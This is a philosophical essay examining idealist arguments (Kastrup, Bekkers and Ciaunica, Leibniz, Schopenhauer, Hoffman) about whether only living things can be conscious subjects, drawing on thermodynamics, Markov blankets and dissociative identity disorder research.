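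But these figures are invented, and so is the assumption that arrows appear at random. We have no law of physics for how often one experience in universal consciousness comes to evoke another. If arrows tend to disappear instead, as seems to happen when people forget things, then disorder would produce separate subjects without any effort. The clinical cases that inspired Kastrup's model may support this, since they involve a mind that is unified when healthy and divides when troubled.

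#### Can a law about appearances limit what appears?

The second law of thermodynamics is a law of physics, and Kastrup holds that physics is entirely about what we perceive, whether directly or through instruments. Bekkers and Ciaunica likewise call physics a map and the Field of Existence the terrain. On both views, the second law describes how things look to a subject, but the argument from entropy uses it to limit which subjects there can be.

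Some features of a map reflect what it represents, and others don't. Lines of different pressure never cross on a weather map because no place has two air pressures at once, but fading ink on an old map doesn't reflect a change in the terrain. Bekkers and Ciaunica need decay to be like the pressure lines. They can plausibly reply that such a regular pattern in the appearances must correspond to something in the field. But that something might be nothing like decay, just as Kastrup thinks that colours and shapes needn't resemble whatever causes them.

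The paper also describes autopoiesis in two ways that are hard to combine. In the main text it is the "necessary physical appearance of dissociation", but in an appendix it is the "causal mechanism" that explains why the boundary persists. If autopoiesis is only how dissociation looks, then some mental process must be keeping the subject separate instead, and we would still need to know why that process has to look like a cell rebuilding its membrane.

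#### Is autopoiesis the only way?

Suppose they can answer all this, and a subject's boundary does need upkeep. Upkeep takes energy, but the second law doesn't require the subject to do the work or make its own parts. A wooden ship can last for centuries if carpenters keep replacing the planks. A whirlpool, the paper's own image of a subject, keeps its shape only while water flows through it, but it doesn't make the water, so it fails the paper's strict test for autopoiesis. Storms raise the same difficulty.

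The thought experiment that opens the paper also involves outside help. Bekkers and Ciaunica imagine that there is only one plug, and you must choose between an AI that says it is afraid to die and a baby born at 36 weeks who can't say anything. The baby makes her own cells, which no incubator could do for her. But she can't yet survive on her own, and it would be absurd to think of her as less of a subject because a machine helps keep her alive.

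Bekkers and Ciaunica would say that a ship's boundary exists only in the plans and habits of the people who look after it, whereas a cell makes its own. A device that fails their strict standard, they write, "never constitutes such a boundary at all". This is perhaps the most attractive idea in the paper, but it comes from their initial definition of a subject by its ability to *hold itself* separate from the field, not from thermodynamics. Kastrup's definition requires only that the subject *be* separate, as a rock pool is separate from the sea at low tide without doing anything to stay that way.

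The argument from entropy supports a weaker claim than Biological Idealism needs. If a subject has a fragile physical boundary and lasts a long time, something must supply the energy to maintain that boundary. A refrigerator meets that condition without being autopoietic. Getting from that condition to autopoiesis requires assuming that a subject must make its own boundary, which is close to the constitutive claim the argument was meant to establish.

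### Markov blankets

Bekkers and Ciaunica introduce the argument by asking how a "Markov blanket" can physically persist despite entropy. The term comes from statistics, where Judea Pearl used it for a set of variables that screens off one part of a system from the rest.

Imagine a submarine without windows. The crew learn about the sea only through their instruments, and affect it only through controls such as the propeller and the rudder. If you knew everything the instruments had shown and everything the controls had done, then learning more about the sea would tell you nothing more about the crew. The instruments and the controls together are the Markov blanket. In the usual terms, the crew are the internal states, the sea is the external states, the instruments are the sensory states and the controls are the active states. Writing *r*, *ψ*, *s* and *a* for these four, the condition is:

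p(*r*, *ψ* | *s*, *a*) = p(*r* | *s*, *a*) × p(*ψ* | *s*, *a*)

Once the state of a Markov blanket is known, the inside and the outside are statistically independent. *The Markov Blanketed Mind*, a post on the Brains blog, summarizes Friston's causal version of this idea, in which internal states can influence external ones only through active states, and external states can influence internal ones only through sensory states.

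The Markov blanket appeals to Kastrup because he needs a boundary that blocks direct access but lets influence through. In the 2017 paper, he takes *r* to be the thoughts of an alter and *ψ* to be the thoughts of universal consciousness outside all alters. He holds that perception arises where they meet and that the physical world consists of perceptions, so he concludes that each alter's physical world *is* its Markov blanket. A year later, he identifies the blanket with the dissociative boundary and says that our skin and sense organs are what it looks like.

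The first of two problems with using Markov blankets in this way is that a blanket in Pearl's sense is part of a model, not a physical object. Someone who chose different variables would get a different blanket. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are tools for making inferences, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between an agent and its environment. They find that writers in this field persistently confuse the two. Entropy can't dissolve a Pearl blanket, so the question that Bekkers and Ciaunica ask makes sense only for a Friston blanket. They would first have to show that the gap between one subject's experiences and another's is a boundary of that kind.

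The second problem is that blankets are too common. The atoms inside a stone affect the air only through the atoms at its surface, so a stone has a blanket too. Friston says in *The Physics of 'As If'* that to be an observer is to possess a Markov blanket. In *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, Friston, Wiese and Hobson (2020) argue that some features of consciousness, such as its unity, follow from the mathematics of any system with a blanket. Kastrup can't accept this, because he denies that stones are subjects. Statistical independence also differs from privacy, because it concerns what you could predict from what. A system could satisfy the formula without having any experiences to keep private.

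An idealist therefore needs another way to pick out the blankets that matter, and Bekkers and Ciaunica can offer autopoiesis. This excludes the stone and includes the bacterium, as they want, but it also includes each living cell in your body, since your cells build and repair their own membranes. They accept this, and describe cells and organs as smaller vortices nested within the larger one. They also say that being a subject is all or nothing, and depends on whether an autopoietic boundary is present. It seems to follow that you consist of trillions of subjects, and we would like to know what makes you a single subject as well. Their account has to answer this if it is meant to explain what separates one subject from another, rather than only give a necessary condition for being a subject.

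### Reading "M = P" as appearance

Bekkers and Ciaunica have another argument that doesn't mention entropy. They borrow its first half from Jaegwon Kim, who defended physicalism about most of the mind. Kim starts from three premises:

- Mental events depend on physical ones, so nothing can change in the mind unless something physical changes too.
- Every physical event has a sufficient physical cause.
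- An effect that has a sufficient physical cause doesn't also have a separate mental one.

Suppose you feel thirsty and reach for a glass. Some state of your brain was enough to move your arm, so a separate feeling of thirst would add nothing. Thirst can make a difference only if it is that brain state. Kim writes this identity as M = P, where M is the mental state and P the physical one.

Physicalists often explain the identity of mental and physical states by saying that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. Pain, for example, is the state that results from injury and makes you pull away. On that account, anything with a state that plays this role is in pain, whatever it is made of, a view called substrate independence. But Kim thought the account couldn't explain how pain feels. Two people could have states with all the same causes and effects and still see different colours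 when they looked at a tomato. He concluded that these feelings are a "mental residue" that has no effects.

Bekkers and Ciaunica accept that M = P, but say that P is how M looks from outside. The feeling of pain is then not left over, because it is what looks like P from outside.

Calling this an identity is a little odd. Kastrup says that one alter's inner experiences *cause* another alter to perceive activity in the first alter's brain, and a cause isn't identical to its effect. The patient's pain is also in a different mind from the neurologist's perception of it. The best solution is to let P stand for what the neurologist sees, not for her seeing it. P would then be the patient's pain under another description, just as the evening star is Venus even though the sight of it is in the astronomer's mind.

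Read this way, however, M = P is only the single-case claim, which would be true of any subject. If a machine were in pain, the currents in its circuits would be how its pain looked from outside. Bekkers and Ciaunica say that you can no more move a subject from its body to silicon than you can separate wetness from water. They may be right, but other liquids, such as alcohol, are also wet, so the comparison doesn't rule out silicon having a subject of its own.

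On this reading, M = P is an identity between tokens, or particular cases, such as your thirst this afternoon and the state your brain was in then. To limit what kinds of body there can be, we would need an identity between types, such as thirst in general and a certain kind of brain state. Even that would only limit which bodies can be thirsty, and wouldn't exclude a subject with a different body and experiences that no human has.

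Bekkers and Ciaunica say that substrate independence no longer follows from M = P on their reading. They are right, and this removes one reason to expect conscious machines. But substrate independence could still be true without following from M = P, and Bekkers and Ciaunica refer back to the argument about boundaries for their case against non-living subjects.

### How strict is the condition?

In one appendix, Bekkers and Ciaunica call autopoiesis a "strict necessary condition for the existence of a subject" and say that this distinguishes their view from Kastrup's. A few pages later they write that Analytic Idealism "cannot logically forbid the possibility of a non-biological subject in principle", which can seem to contradict the first claim.

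There are two charitable ways to reconcile them, and both keep the strict condition. By "non-biological" they may mean only "not made of the usual biochemistry", since they go on to say that such a subject would have to be autopoietic and so would be a new form of life. Or they may mean that a non-autopoietic subject is logically possible but ruled out by the laws of nature, like a mile-wide ball of uranium-235.

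But Bekkers and Ciaunica don't always state their claim so strictly. In the title of the later passage, they write of the "implausibility" of non-autopoietic subjects, not their impossibility, and on the conference slide they call autopoiesis "the clearest empirical criterion we have" for an experiencing subject. Kastrup could agree with that, since he too rests his case on what is plausible. Autopoiesis could be the clearest sign of a subject even if some subjects lack it.

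The second law supports only nomic necessity, and even this needs a small qualification because the law is statistical. Entropy can fall by chance, and it does in very small systems over very short times. That hardly matters for anything the size of an animal, and we need only a law of nature to know what anyone could build.

They claim that autopoiesis is *constitutive* of being a subject, on the grounds that a boundary would otherwise decay. But in a world where nothing decayed, a subject that had once become separate would stay separate, and by their own reasoning it would not need autopoiesis. Similarly, you need a coat to stay warm in a cold country, but wearing a coat is not part of being warm. So even if every step of the argument from entropy were sound, it would show that autopoiesis is how subjects survive in a world like ours, and leave open what a subject is.

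### Life and consciousness without idealism

Some philosophers and scientists tie consciousness to life without being idealists. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a materialist, does so in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016). He thinks philosophers wrongly picture the matter we are made of as something like a machine with cogs, and can't see how it could feel anything. The inside of a cell is more like a storm, where water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second, and the cell works by nudging this random motion in useful directions. He argues that processes of this kind can probably run by themselves only in water and at a scale of nanometres, so there may be fewer possible forms of metabolism than we imagine.

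Godfrey-Smith asks how hard it would be for conscious things not to be alive, given what matter is like and how it ends up on planets. He chooses this question over the standard philosophical ones about necessity because he thinks logical possibility is too weak to be of interest and nomic possibility is hard to assess directly. He concludes that life could hardly have begun on dry land at the scale of familiar machines, though living things might later build something with a different relation to energy. His conclusion is more modest than Bekkers and Ciaunica's, and he gives more of the physics behind it.

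He also disagrees with Kastrup about which organisms have experiences. He calls bacteria "proto-cognitive" because they sense their surroundings and respond in ways that keep them alive, but he looks for the origin of experience in animals and their nervous systems.

Anil Seth (2024), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that consciousness depends on our being living organisms, and that computation alone may not be enough for it. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the present course but becomes more plausible as systems become more like brains or more like living things. Seth also appeals to autopoiesis. *Only what is alive can be conscious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him as saying that a single neuron is "regenerating the conditions and material basis for its own continued existence". He thinks this is one way brains differ from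 computers, in which software and hardware can be cleanly separated.

Seth's view also has critics. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a long post in the newsletter *Meditations on Digital Minds*, is by a writer who had previously thought biological naturalism important but "poorly motivated".

Godfrey-Smith's paper also challenges Bekkers and Ciaunica's claim that a physicalist who identifies mental states by their roles is committed to substrate independence. Godfrey-Smith identifies mental states by their roles but rejects the claim that minds like ours could run on very different hardware. If the roles that matter include the fine details of how a cell manages its energy, very few materials could play them. So a physicalist can consistently deny that ordinary computers are conscious.

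Idealism does give a reason to look for a process that makes boundaries. A physicalist has to explain what produces experience, and it isn't clear why a boundary would help. An idealist already has experience everywhere and only needs to explain what divides it. This would explain why autopoiesis is the feature of life that matters, rather than breathing or reproduction. But idealism also weakens the next step, because an idealist can't assume that a law about how things look is also a law about what separates subjects.

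Bekkers and Ciaunica summarize their argument in three steps: Biological Idealism is better than physicalism, autopoiesis is necessary for subjects within it, and present AI systems aren't autopoietic. But their reasons for preferring Biological Idealism to physicalism are reasons for preferring idealism in general. They say that it posits only one basic kind of thing, avoids the hard problem and fits modern physics, and they say the same of Analytic Idealism. A reader could accept all of this and still prefer Kastrup's Analytic Idealism. To persuade that reader, they would have to rely on the biology, which Seth and Godfrey-Smith can use just as well without idealism.

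## Leibniz, Schopenhauer and Hoffman on subjects and bodies

Kastrup and his critics Bekkers and Ciaunica give different reasons for thinking that every subject is alive, but they agree that no stone or laptop is a subject. Other idealists differ about which things are subjects, which suggests that idealism alone does not settle the matter. In *Monadology* (1714), Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz holds that every created mind has an organic body and that even the smallest speck of matter contains such minds. In *The World as Will and Representation* (1819), Arthur Schopenhauer claims that a falling stone has the same inner nature as he does, but that only animals perceive anything. In *Objects of consciousness* (2014), Donald Hoffman and Chetan Prakash define a conscious subject without mentioning life.

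### Leibniz's organic bodies

Leibniz reasons that whatever has parts must ultimately consist of things that have none, which he calls monads. Monads have no size or shape, so they can differ only in their perceptions and in the inner striving that carries each from one perception to the next. Nothing can enter a monad from outside, and nothing in nature can take it apart. Unlike Kastrup, Leibniz therefore doesn't have to explain how one mind divides into many. The argument from entropy requires subjects to work to stay separate, but monads don't have to.

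Most monads are not conscious in the ordinary sense. Leibniz compares them to a person who has fainted and still has countless small perceptions, none of which stands out. He reserves the word "soul" for monads with more distinct perceptions and memory, like that of a dog that runs from a stick because it remembers being hit. So his claim that every created monad has a body covers far more than conscious subjects.

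His reason for giving them organic bodies is roughly this:

1. Every monad represents the whole universe, and does so by representing its own body more distinctly than anything else.
2. The universe follows a perfect order.
3. So there is order in each monad's perceptions.
4. So there is order in the body through which it represents the universe, and that body is organic.

Leibniz calls a body organic if it is a machine whose parts are also machines, and so on without end. He doesn't mean that it metabolizes or contains carbon. A fragment of brass from the tooth of a clock wheel doesn't show what the wheel was for, but he thinks you never reach a fragment like that in a living body, however finely you divide it. He compares matter to a pond full of fish in which every drop of fluid in every fish is another such pond.

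Leibniz holds that a living body has one dominant monad, which in an animal is its soul, and that its limbs and fluids contain other living things with dominant monads of their own. A clock has no dominant monad, so on his view it is not a subject, though its brass is full of subjects, as a pond is full of fish.

The fourth step of the argument is weak. Leibniz also believes that there is no empty space, so every movement affects all other bodies at least slightly, and someone who saw everything could read the whole universe in any body, including the brass tooth. Representing the universe therefore doesn't distinguish a cat from a clock. Leibniz adds that animals have sense organs, which gather many rays of light so that some perceptions stand out, but a camera lens gathers light too. Only the endless organization excludes the camera, and it isn't obvious why an orderly universe would need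 subjects to have it.

People often cite another passage from Leibniz against conscious machines. He asks us to imagine a machine that thinks and feels, enlarged until we could walk into it like a mill. Inside we would find parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception. But we would find the same in an enlarged brain, and Leibniz calls living bodies machines too. He concludes that perception belongs to simple substances, not to anything with parts. His argument therefore applies equally to every kind of body, and can't explain why cats have souls and clocks don't.

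#### Necessary, or only the best arrangement?

Leibniz writes that a living thing's body is *always* organic, and he claims to have given reasons why things could not be otherwise than they are. But he also distinguishes truths of reason, which nobody can deny without contradiction, from truths of fact, which depend on God's choice of the best among infinitely many possible worlds. The perfect order of the universe is a truth of fact, because a worse world, in which some subjects had disorderly bodies, would involve no contradiction. So the organic body seems to belong to the order God chose, and of the three strengths of "must", it comes closest to nomic necessity.

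Having a body of *some* kind may be necessary in a stronger sense. Leibniz says that God alone has no body. God perceives everything distinctly, whereas a created monad is limited by its nature and perceives most things confusedly. In the *Theodicy* (1710) he argues that a creature with only distinct thoughts would be a god, and that wherever there are confused thoughts there is matter. If he is right, a finite subject with no body at all is impossible. He also says that every such subject has an *organic* body, but the argument from confusion doesn't show this, because a mind could also perceive the world confusedly from an inorganic body, such as a clock.

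To exclude a non-living subject, then, Leibniz relies on a further premise about the order God chose. His definition of a living thing as any monad together with its body also helps. To a lesser extent, he draws on studies of plants and insects which suggested that organic bodies always grow from seeds, and he infers that no animal ever begins from nothing. On his view, monads begin only when God creates them, so neither an engineer nor a parent could make a new subject. Parents only help an animal that already exists to grow.

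The main objection comes from biology. A cat's cells contain molecules that deserve to be called machines, but those molecules consist of atoms, and a carbon atom in a cat is just like one in a lump of coal. The cat's organization therefore ends at some level, as the clock's does, though at a smaller scale. Taken literally, Leibniz's standard implies that no body is organic. His best reply would be to drop the requirement that organization continue to infinity and require only that it go deep enough, since the cat is organized from its limbs down to its molecules and the clock only down to the teeth of its wheels. That difference is real, but it is one of degree, and engineers can reduce it by building machines with finer parts. We also can't infer from the perfect order of the universe how deep the organization has to go.

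### Schopenhauer: will everywhere, knowledge only in animals

Schopenhauer starts from our own body, the only one each of us knows in two ways. When you raise your arm, you can see it go up, as you might see anyone's arm go up, but you also know the movement from the inside, as something you will. He holds that the willing and the movement are a single event, not a cause followed by its effect, and that a plan to raise your arm tomorrow is not yet an act of will. He extends this to the whole body, so that teeth and intestines are what hunger looks like from outside. Bekkers and Ciaunica interpret the identity of mental and physical states in much the same way.

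He then asks whether other bodies have an inner nature too. Schopenhauer thinks that nobody could refute a person who insisted that everything except himself is mere appearance, but that anyone who seriously believed this could be found only in a madhouse. If other bodies do have an inner nature, will is the only such nature we are acquainted with, so he attributes it to all of them. He begins with people and animals and goes on to plants, forming crystals, magnets turning north and falling stones. Spinoza had remarked that a stone flying through the air, if it were conscious, would believe it was moving by its own choice, and Schopenhauer adds that the stone would be right.

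Schopenhauer uses the word "will" because our own case is the one we know best, but he doesn't mean that a falling stone wants to reach the ground. Most of what goes with willing in us, such as having reasons and picturing a goal, is absent from the rest of nature. Even animals often act without any idea of the result, as when a bird in its first year builds a nest for eggs it has never seen.

Schopenhauer reserves knowledge, in a broad sense that includes perception, for animals. A billiard ball moves because another ball hits it, and a plant bends because light stimulates it, but a dog crosses the kitchen because it has seen the meat. He calls causes that work through perception "motives". He thinks that knowledge first appears in creatures that have to look for their food, and that it always comes with a brain or, in simpler animals, a cluster of nerve cells. In the second volume, which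 he added in 1844, he states that the will in itself has no consciousness. He holds that consciousness depends on the intellect, which is a function of the brain, and he calls the brain a parasite on the rest of the organism.

Schopenhauer separates being an appearance of will from being able to perceive. He holds that an oak and a stone are both appearances of will, though neither perceives anything. Kastrup, who has written a book on Schopenhauer, does not make this separation. He takes the oak, but not the stone, to be the appearance of a subject with experiences of its own.

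Schopenhauer thinks everything has an inner nature, so if that were enough to make something a subject, everything would be one. But he doesn't consider a stone much of an individual, because he thinks individuality almost disappears outside living things, with crystals as a partial exception. If a subject is an individual that perceives, then on his view it needs a brain. He bases this mainly on the observations that animals with nervous systems perceive and that whatever damages or tires the brain also weakens the intellect.

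Schopenhauer's account of what knowledge is for explains only why animals have it, and a robot that must find its charging point before its battery runs down has a similar problem to solve. Schopenhauer could answer that a table expresses only the natural forces in its material, such as weight and rigidity, because its form comes from a human concept. By the same reasoning, the robot's copper and silicon would be appearances of will, but its search for the charging point would express the designer's purpose, not the robot's. This further premise is doubtful, because breeders shaped the sheepdog to suit a human purpose and nobody concludes that the dog has no purposes of its own.

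The historian of philosophy Eduard Zeller objected that Schopenhauer argues in a circle. Schopenhauer holds that physical objects, including the brain, exist only as representations in a knowing mind, but he also says that the knowing mind depends on a brain. Each seems to need the other to exist first. Schopenhauer had noticed a version of this problem himself. He thought that the whole world before there were animals depended on the first eye that opened, and that this eye depended on everything that had happened before it.

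Schopenhauer's best reply is to distinguish the brain as it appears from the brain as it is in itself. In itself, the brain is the will to know, which appears from outside as a brain, just as the will to walk appears as a foot. The intellect then depends on that will, not on an anatomist's perception of a brain. This seems to remove the circularity, but it weakens the case against non-living subjects, because dissection can show only how the will to know appears in particular animals, which is again the single-case claim.

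### Hoffman's conscious agents

Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop. The icon for a file may be blue and rectangular, but the file is neither, and the icon is useful because it hides the computer's circuits. He and his colleagues simulated hundreds of thousands of evolutionary contests between ways of perceiving. Those that tracked the true state of the world nearly always died out when they competed with those that tracked only what mattered for survival and reproduction. Hoffman and Prakash conclude that physical objects, and even space and time, are icons on our species' desktop.

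This would give the bias in our search for subjects an evolutionary origin. Our ancestors needed to notice predators, mates and food, and a desktop that evolved for that purpose would make animals stand out whether or not there were subjects elsewhere.

#### The definition

To say what lies behind the desktop, Hoffman and Prakash define a conscious agent as a list of six items:

C = (X, G, P, D, A, N)

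Here X is the set of experiences the agent could have, and G is the set of actions it could take. The next three items are probabilistic maps, which also involve the states of the world, W:

- P, for perception, gives the probability of each experience in X for every state of the world.
- D, for decision, gives the probability of each action in G for every experience.
- A, for action, gives the probability of each new state of the world for every action.

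N is a whole number that counts the steps. If there are finitely many possibilities, each map is a table of probabilities in which each row adds up to 1. Imagine an agent that can taste only sweet and bitter, and can only swallow or spit. In its table D, the row for a sweet taste might give a 90% chance of swallowing and a 10% chance of spitting.

Hoffman and Prakash define a conscious agent without mentioning life, metabolism, a boundary that needs upkeep, or goals. They left out goals on purpose, to allow for agents that have none. Their view is idealist because of a separate hypothesis, conscious realism, that the world W consists entirely of conscious agents. Whatever one agent perceives is then the result of what other agents do.

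#### How agents combine

Two agents are joined when each one's actions are the other's perceptions, so that P₁ = A₂ and P₂ = A₁, and their counters keep step. Hoffman and Prakash prove that the pair then meets the definition of a conscious agent. Each experience of the new agent is a pair of experiences, one from each member, and each of its actions is a pair of actions. Its decisions follow the rule:

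D((x₁, x₂), (g₁, g₂)) = D₁(x₁, g₁) × D₂(x₂, g₂)

If one agent sees only brightness and another sees only hue, the new agent they form can supposedly see hues of varying brightness. The original agents continue to exist alongside it.

A reader of an early draft pointed out that multiplying two independent decisions gives two decisions, not one. Hoffman and Prakash reply that the agents influence each other more and more as they interact. In their simplest example, each agent has two possible experiences and two possible actions, which makes 16 joint states. Every map copies what it receives, and the states fall into six cycles, the longest with four states. If one agent reverses its decisions, there are two cycles of eight states instead. So the pair has a pattern that depends on both agents. But two chess players also influence each other's every move, and we don't usually think a third player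 has both their experiences.

The proof also makes it very easy for something to count as a subject. Hoffman and Prakash conjecture that *any* group of agents in a network forms a further agent, even if its members don't interact directly. If they are right, and you and your dentist are both conscious agents, then the two of you form another one, though no organism corresponds to it. The theory would then include an enormous number of non-living subjects.

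*A Multiscale Logic of Collective Intelligence*, a later talk by Hoffman and Prakash, starts from even less, just experiences that change. Suppose an observer who sees red has a 20% chance of seeing red next, a 30% chance of green and a 50% chance of blue, and that after blue she sees red or green equally often. A smaller observer has the same experiences except for blue. After red, the smaller observer sees red again with probability 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45, and green with probability 0.55. The hidden blue experiences affect what the smaller observer sees, much as experiences outside Kastrup's alter affect the alter. But nothing has to maintain this separation, because it follows from leaving blue out.

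#### What Hoffman says about machines

Hoffman (2015), answering the website Edge's annual question about machines that think, suggested that the variety of animal intelligence could help us imagine how AIs might think and feel. He and the philosopher Robert Prentner addressed consciousness more directly in *Interfacing consciousness* (Prentner and Hoffman 2024), where they write that computation can't give rise to consciousness if consciousness is fundamental. They think AI could help change our "desktop", the interface through which we perceive the world, so that it shows us more of the conscious agents that already exist.

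In the same paper, Prentner and Hoffman say that consciousness first becomes visible to us in living beings, but that this may be due to the limits of our desktop. They think we can treat agency as something only living things have for most practical purposes, though strictly speaking this is false. Hoffman told the BBC in February 2026 that no one knows how to get a specific conscious experience out of an AI, or even how to start (*'We feel it in our bones'*, 2026).

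None of this favours organisms over machines in principle. Prentner and Hoffman deny that computation creates consciousness because they think nothing physical does. Hoffman and Prakash likewise deny that neurons create it, since they regard neurons as icons with no causal powers. Neither the definition of an agent nor any further premise excludes a non-living subject. Only observation suggests a link between consciousness and life, and on Hoffman's theory we should expect observation to mislead us here.

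The most serious objection is that the definition doesn't seem to be about consciousness. The same six items could describe a thermostat, which registers "cold" or "warm" and changes the room by switching the heating on or off. Hoffman and Prakash reply that using the whole numbers to count apples doesn't stop anyone from using them to count oranges. They say the same set X might represent both a person's conscious experiences of colour and the unconscious colour judgments of a robot built to imitate her.

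That is a good defence of the mathematics, since a model can be useful even if it applies to more than one thing. But it means we can't tell whether a robot is conscious by checking that it fits the definition. We would first have to know whether the items in its X were experiences.

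## Dissociative identity disorder: several subjects in one body

Kastrup's account depends on one mind being able to become many, and he thinks psychiatrists have seen this happen. People with dissociative identity disorder, known until 1994 as multiple personality disorder, alternate between two or more personality states, which can differ in name, voice, attitudes and reported age. They also have memory gaps too large to be ordinary forgetting. Below, "clinical alters" means these personality states, not alters in Kastrup's wider sense.

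Kastrup concludes that "different alters are different subjects". He uses the philosopher Sam Coleman's definition of a subject as a point of view with a private field of experience. Clinical alters would clearly meet this definition if two of them could be conscious at once, neither having access to the other's experience. Kastrup (2017) says in *On the Plausibility of Idealism* that there is compelling evidence that they can. Some of it comes from the Boston physician Morton Prince, who around 1900 treated a woman he called Miss Beauchamp. One of her clinical alters apparently stayed awake and active while another was dealing with the world. The philosopher Stephen Braude has described clinical alters that compete for control of the body and play tricks on each other.

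These reports suggest that a lot goes on outside the awareness of whichever clinical alter is speaking, but they are weaker evidence of a second subject. Because the clinical alters share one mouth, an alter who says she was watching all along usually has to say so afterwards. She may be reconstructing this, like people who are sure they lay awake all night when they in fact slept. Kastrup therefore also relies on two later studies that measured brain activity.

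### Patients and actors in a scanner

In *Dissociative Part-Dependent Resting-State Activity in Dissociative Identity Disorder* (2014), Schlumpf, Reinders and colleagues compared women who had the disorder with actors who imitated it. They worked from a theory that distinguishes two main kinds of clinical alter. An "apparently normal part" gets on with daily life and avoids traumatic memories, while an "emotional part" is stuck in them.

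The team recruited 15 patients who had learned in therapy to switch between two such parts on request. They also recruited 15 actors, who read about the theory, watched a video of a patient switching, invented two parts of their own and practised at least three times. As each part, everyone lay with closed eyes for five minutes in a scanner that measured blood flow in the brain. Between scans the patients switched, sometimes with the help of a cuddly toy or other personal object.

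The final analysis covered 11 patients and 12 actors. It excluded the others for reasons such as moving too much. One excluded patient fell asleep as one part and switched several times as the other. As the emotional part, patients had more blood flow in areas involved in bodily sensation, movement and thinking about oneself. As the apparently normal part, they had more in the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses. The actors instead had more activity in visual areas in one role and in areas linked to empathy in the other. This fits their reports that they had pictured another person and tried to feel what she felt.

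Kastrup infers that dissociation has a recognizable appearance from outside. The results are consistent with this, but the evidence is weak. There were only 15 patients, and 13 of them were on medication. The team corrected for the number of comparisons they planned, but not for making each one at many thousands of points in the brain, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Everyone also began with the apparently normal part, so time spent in the scanner may explain some of the other differences. The actors, too, had more blood flow in the thalamus in their first role.

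More importantly for Kastrup, the actors' brain activity also differed between their two roles. If two patterns of brain activity were enough for two subjects, each actor would have become two subjects. The study suggests that having the disorder is different from acting it, but a patient could still be a single subject who alternates between two very different states.

### Blind in some states and sighted in others

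The other study concerns one German patient, B.T., who lost her sight after an accident at the age of twenty. Doctors attributed her blindness to damage to the visual areas of her brain. About fifteen years later, during psychotherapy, some of her ten clinical alters began to see. *Suppression of afferent visual information in a patient with dissociative identity disorder* (Strasburger, Waldvogel and colleagues, 2010) describes her when she had regained sight in one state. By the time of *Sight and blindness in the same person* (Strasburger and Waldvogel, 2015), she had several sighted states and could switch between sight and blindness within seconds.

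Strasburger and Waldvogel recorded her visual evoked potentials, the brain's electrical responses to visual stimuli. In sighted states her responses were normal, with a clear peak about a tenth of a second after the stimulus, but in blind states no response was detectable. Strasburger and Waldvogel suggest that her brain was blocking signals from her eyes at an early stage, possibly in the thalamus.

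The pseudonymous science blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Multiple Personalities, Blindness and the Brain*, finds the result remarkable but wants further tests. An experienced tester watched B.T. to make sure she looked at the stimuli, but B.T. could still have let her eyes go out of focus, deliberately or not, and an observer would find this hard to spot. The stimuli were large and bright, though, so the blur would have had to be extreme.

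Kastrup cites the case as evidence of the "literally blinding power of dissociation". Even if B.T.'s brain did block the signals, this is odd evidence for separate subjects. On his view, if a sighted alter had kept seeing while a blind one was in control, the sighted alter's experience should have appeared as brain activity. There was no visual response, so it looks as though nobody in B.T. was seeing at that moment. Strasburger and Waldvogel themselves compare her blindness to the way a healthy brain can suppress the image from one eye during a squint, which we don't usually take as evidence that a second subject is seeing through that eye.

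### Trauma or suggestion

Many clinicians trace the disorder to severe abuse or neglect in childhood. Critics such as the psychologist Nicholas Spanos have argued instead for the sociocognitive model, which holds that patients learn from therapists, books and films to understand their distress as the work of several personalities, and to live accordingly. Defenders of this model point out that the literature contained fewer than a hundred cases before 1970 but thousands by the late 1980s, after the book and film *Sybil* had made the diagnosis famous. They also note that healthy people who report more dissociation tend to be more prone to fantasy, and suspect that some memories of abuse are false.

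Schlumpf and colleagues reply that studies that followed children as they grew up support a link between early trauma and later dissociation, that patients are not especially prone to fantasy, and that nobody has shown a therapist producing a genuine case. They also cite *Fact or Factitious?* (Reinders and colleagues, 2012), an earlier experiment with 11 patients and 18 healthy women, ten of them highly fantasy-prone. The healthy women simulated two identity states while listening to accounts of neutral and painful memories. Neither the fantasy-prone women nor the others reproduced the patients' brain activity and bodily reactions.

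This is good evidence that patients aren't simply acting, but the sociocognitive model doesn't require them to be. Someone who has sincerely lived as several people for years, for whatever reason, will probably differ from a volunteer who has rehearsed a few times. There are also fewer independent results than publications. *Functional Neuroimaging in Dissociative Disorders*, a systematic review from 2022, includes a later study by Reinders and colleagues with the same group sizes of 11 and 18, so that study probably reports on the same women. Ellert Nijenhuis, who helped develop the theory of apparently normal and emotional parts, is an author of both the 2012 and 2014 studies.

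The two sides have moved closer together. In 2013, the psychiatrist Vedat Şar and colleagues argued that the two models are not opposed. In 2022, Steven Jay Lynn and colleagues, several of whom had long criticized the trauma model, proposed a framework in which trauma, suggestion, poor sleep and trouble regulating emotions can all contribute to the disorder. Researchers still dispute how much each contributes.

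The cause of the disorder matters less to an idealist than one might expect. Suggestion could conceivably divide a mind into several subjects, and trauma could leave one subject with badly disconnected states. Schlumpf and colleagues firmly favour trauma as the cause, but they describe what a patient feels "as" one part or another, and they call the parts subsystems of a single personality. You can accept their whole account of trauma and still think that each patient is one subject.

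Memory experiments are more relevant. From 2003 on, the Dutch psychologist Rafaële Huntjens and colleagues had patients learn material in one identity and then tested them in another that reported no memory of it. The patients' responses showed that at least some of the material had transferred. Kastrup allows influences to cross a dissociative boundary, so he could count this as one. But recognizing a word you have learned is very close to one mental content evoking another, which the boundary is supposed to prevent.

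### Counting subjects and living boundaries

If Kastrup is right that clinical alters are subjects, then B.T. contains ten subjects who share one skin, one bloodstream and one metabolism. Something must keep them separate from one another, but it can't be a living boundary, because there isn't one between them.

Bekkers and Ciaunica claim that every subject has a living body, on the grounds that only autopoiesis can keep a subject separate. If B.T.'s clinical alters are separate subjects, something else can do it too. This counts against the reason but doesn't refute the claim, since the alters do have a living body, which they share.

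The case also challenges Kastrup's argument that a subject's experience and control have the same limits as its body. A clinical alter who isn't in charge can't move B.T.'s arm just by intending to, and the blind alters don't see the light that hits her retina. If each alter is a subject, B.T.'s skin doesn't mark the limits of what any of them can feel and do.

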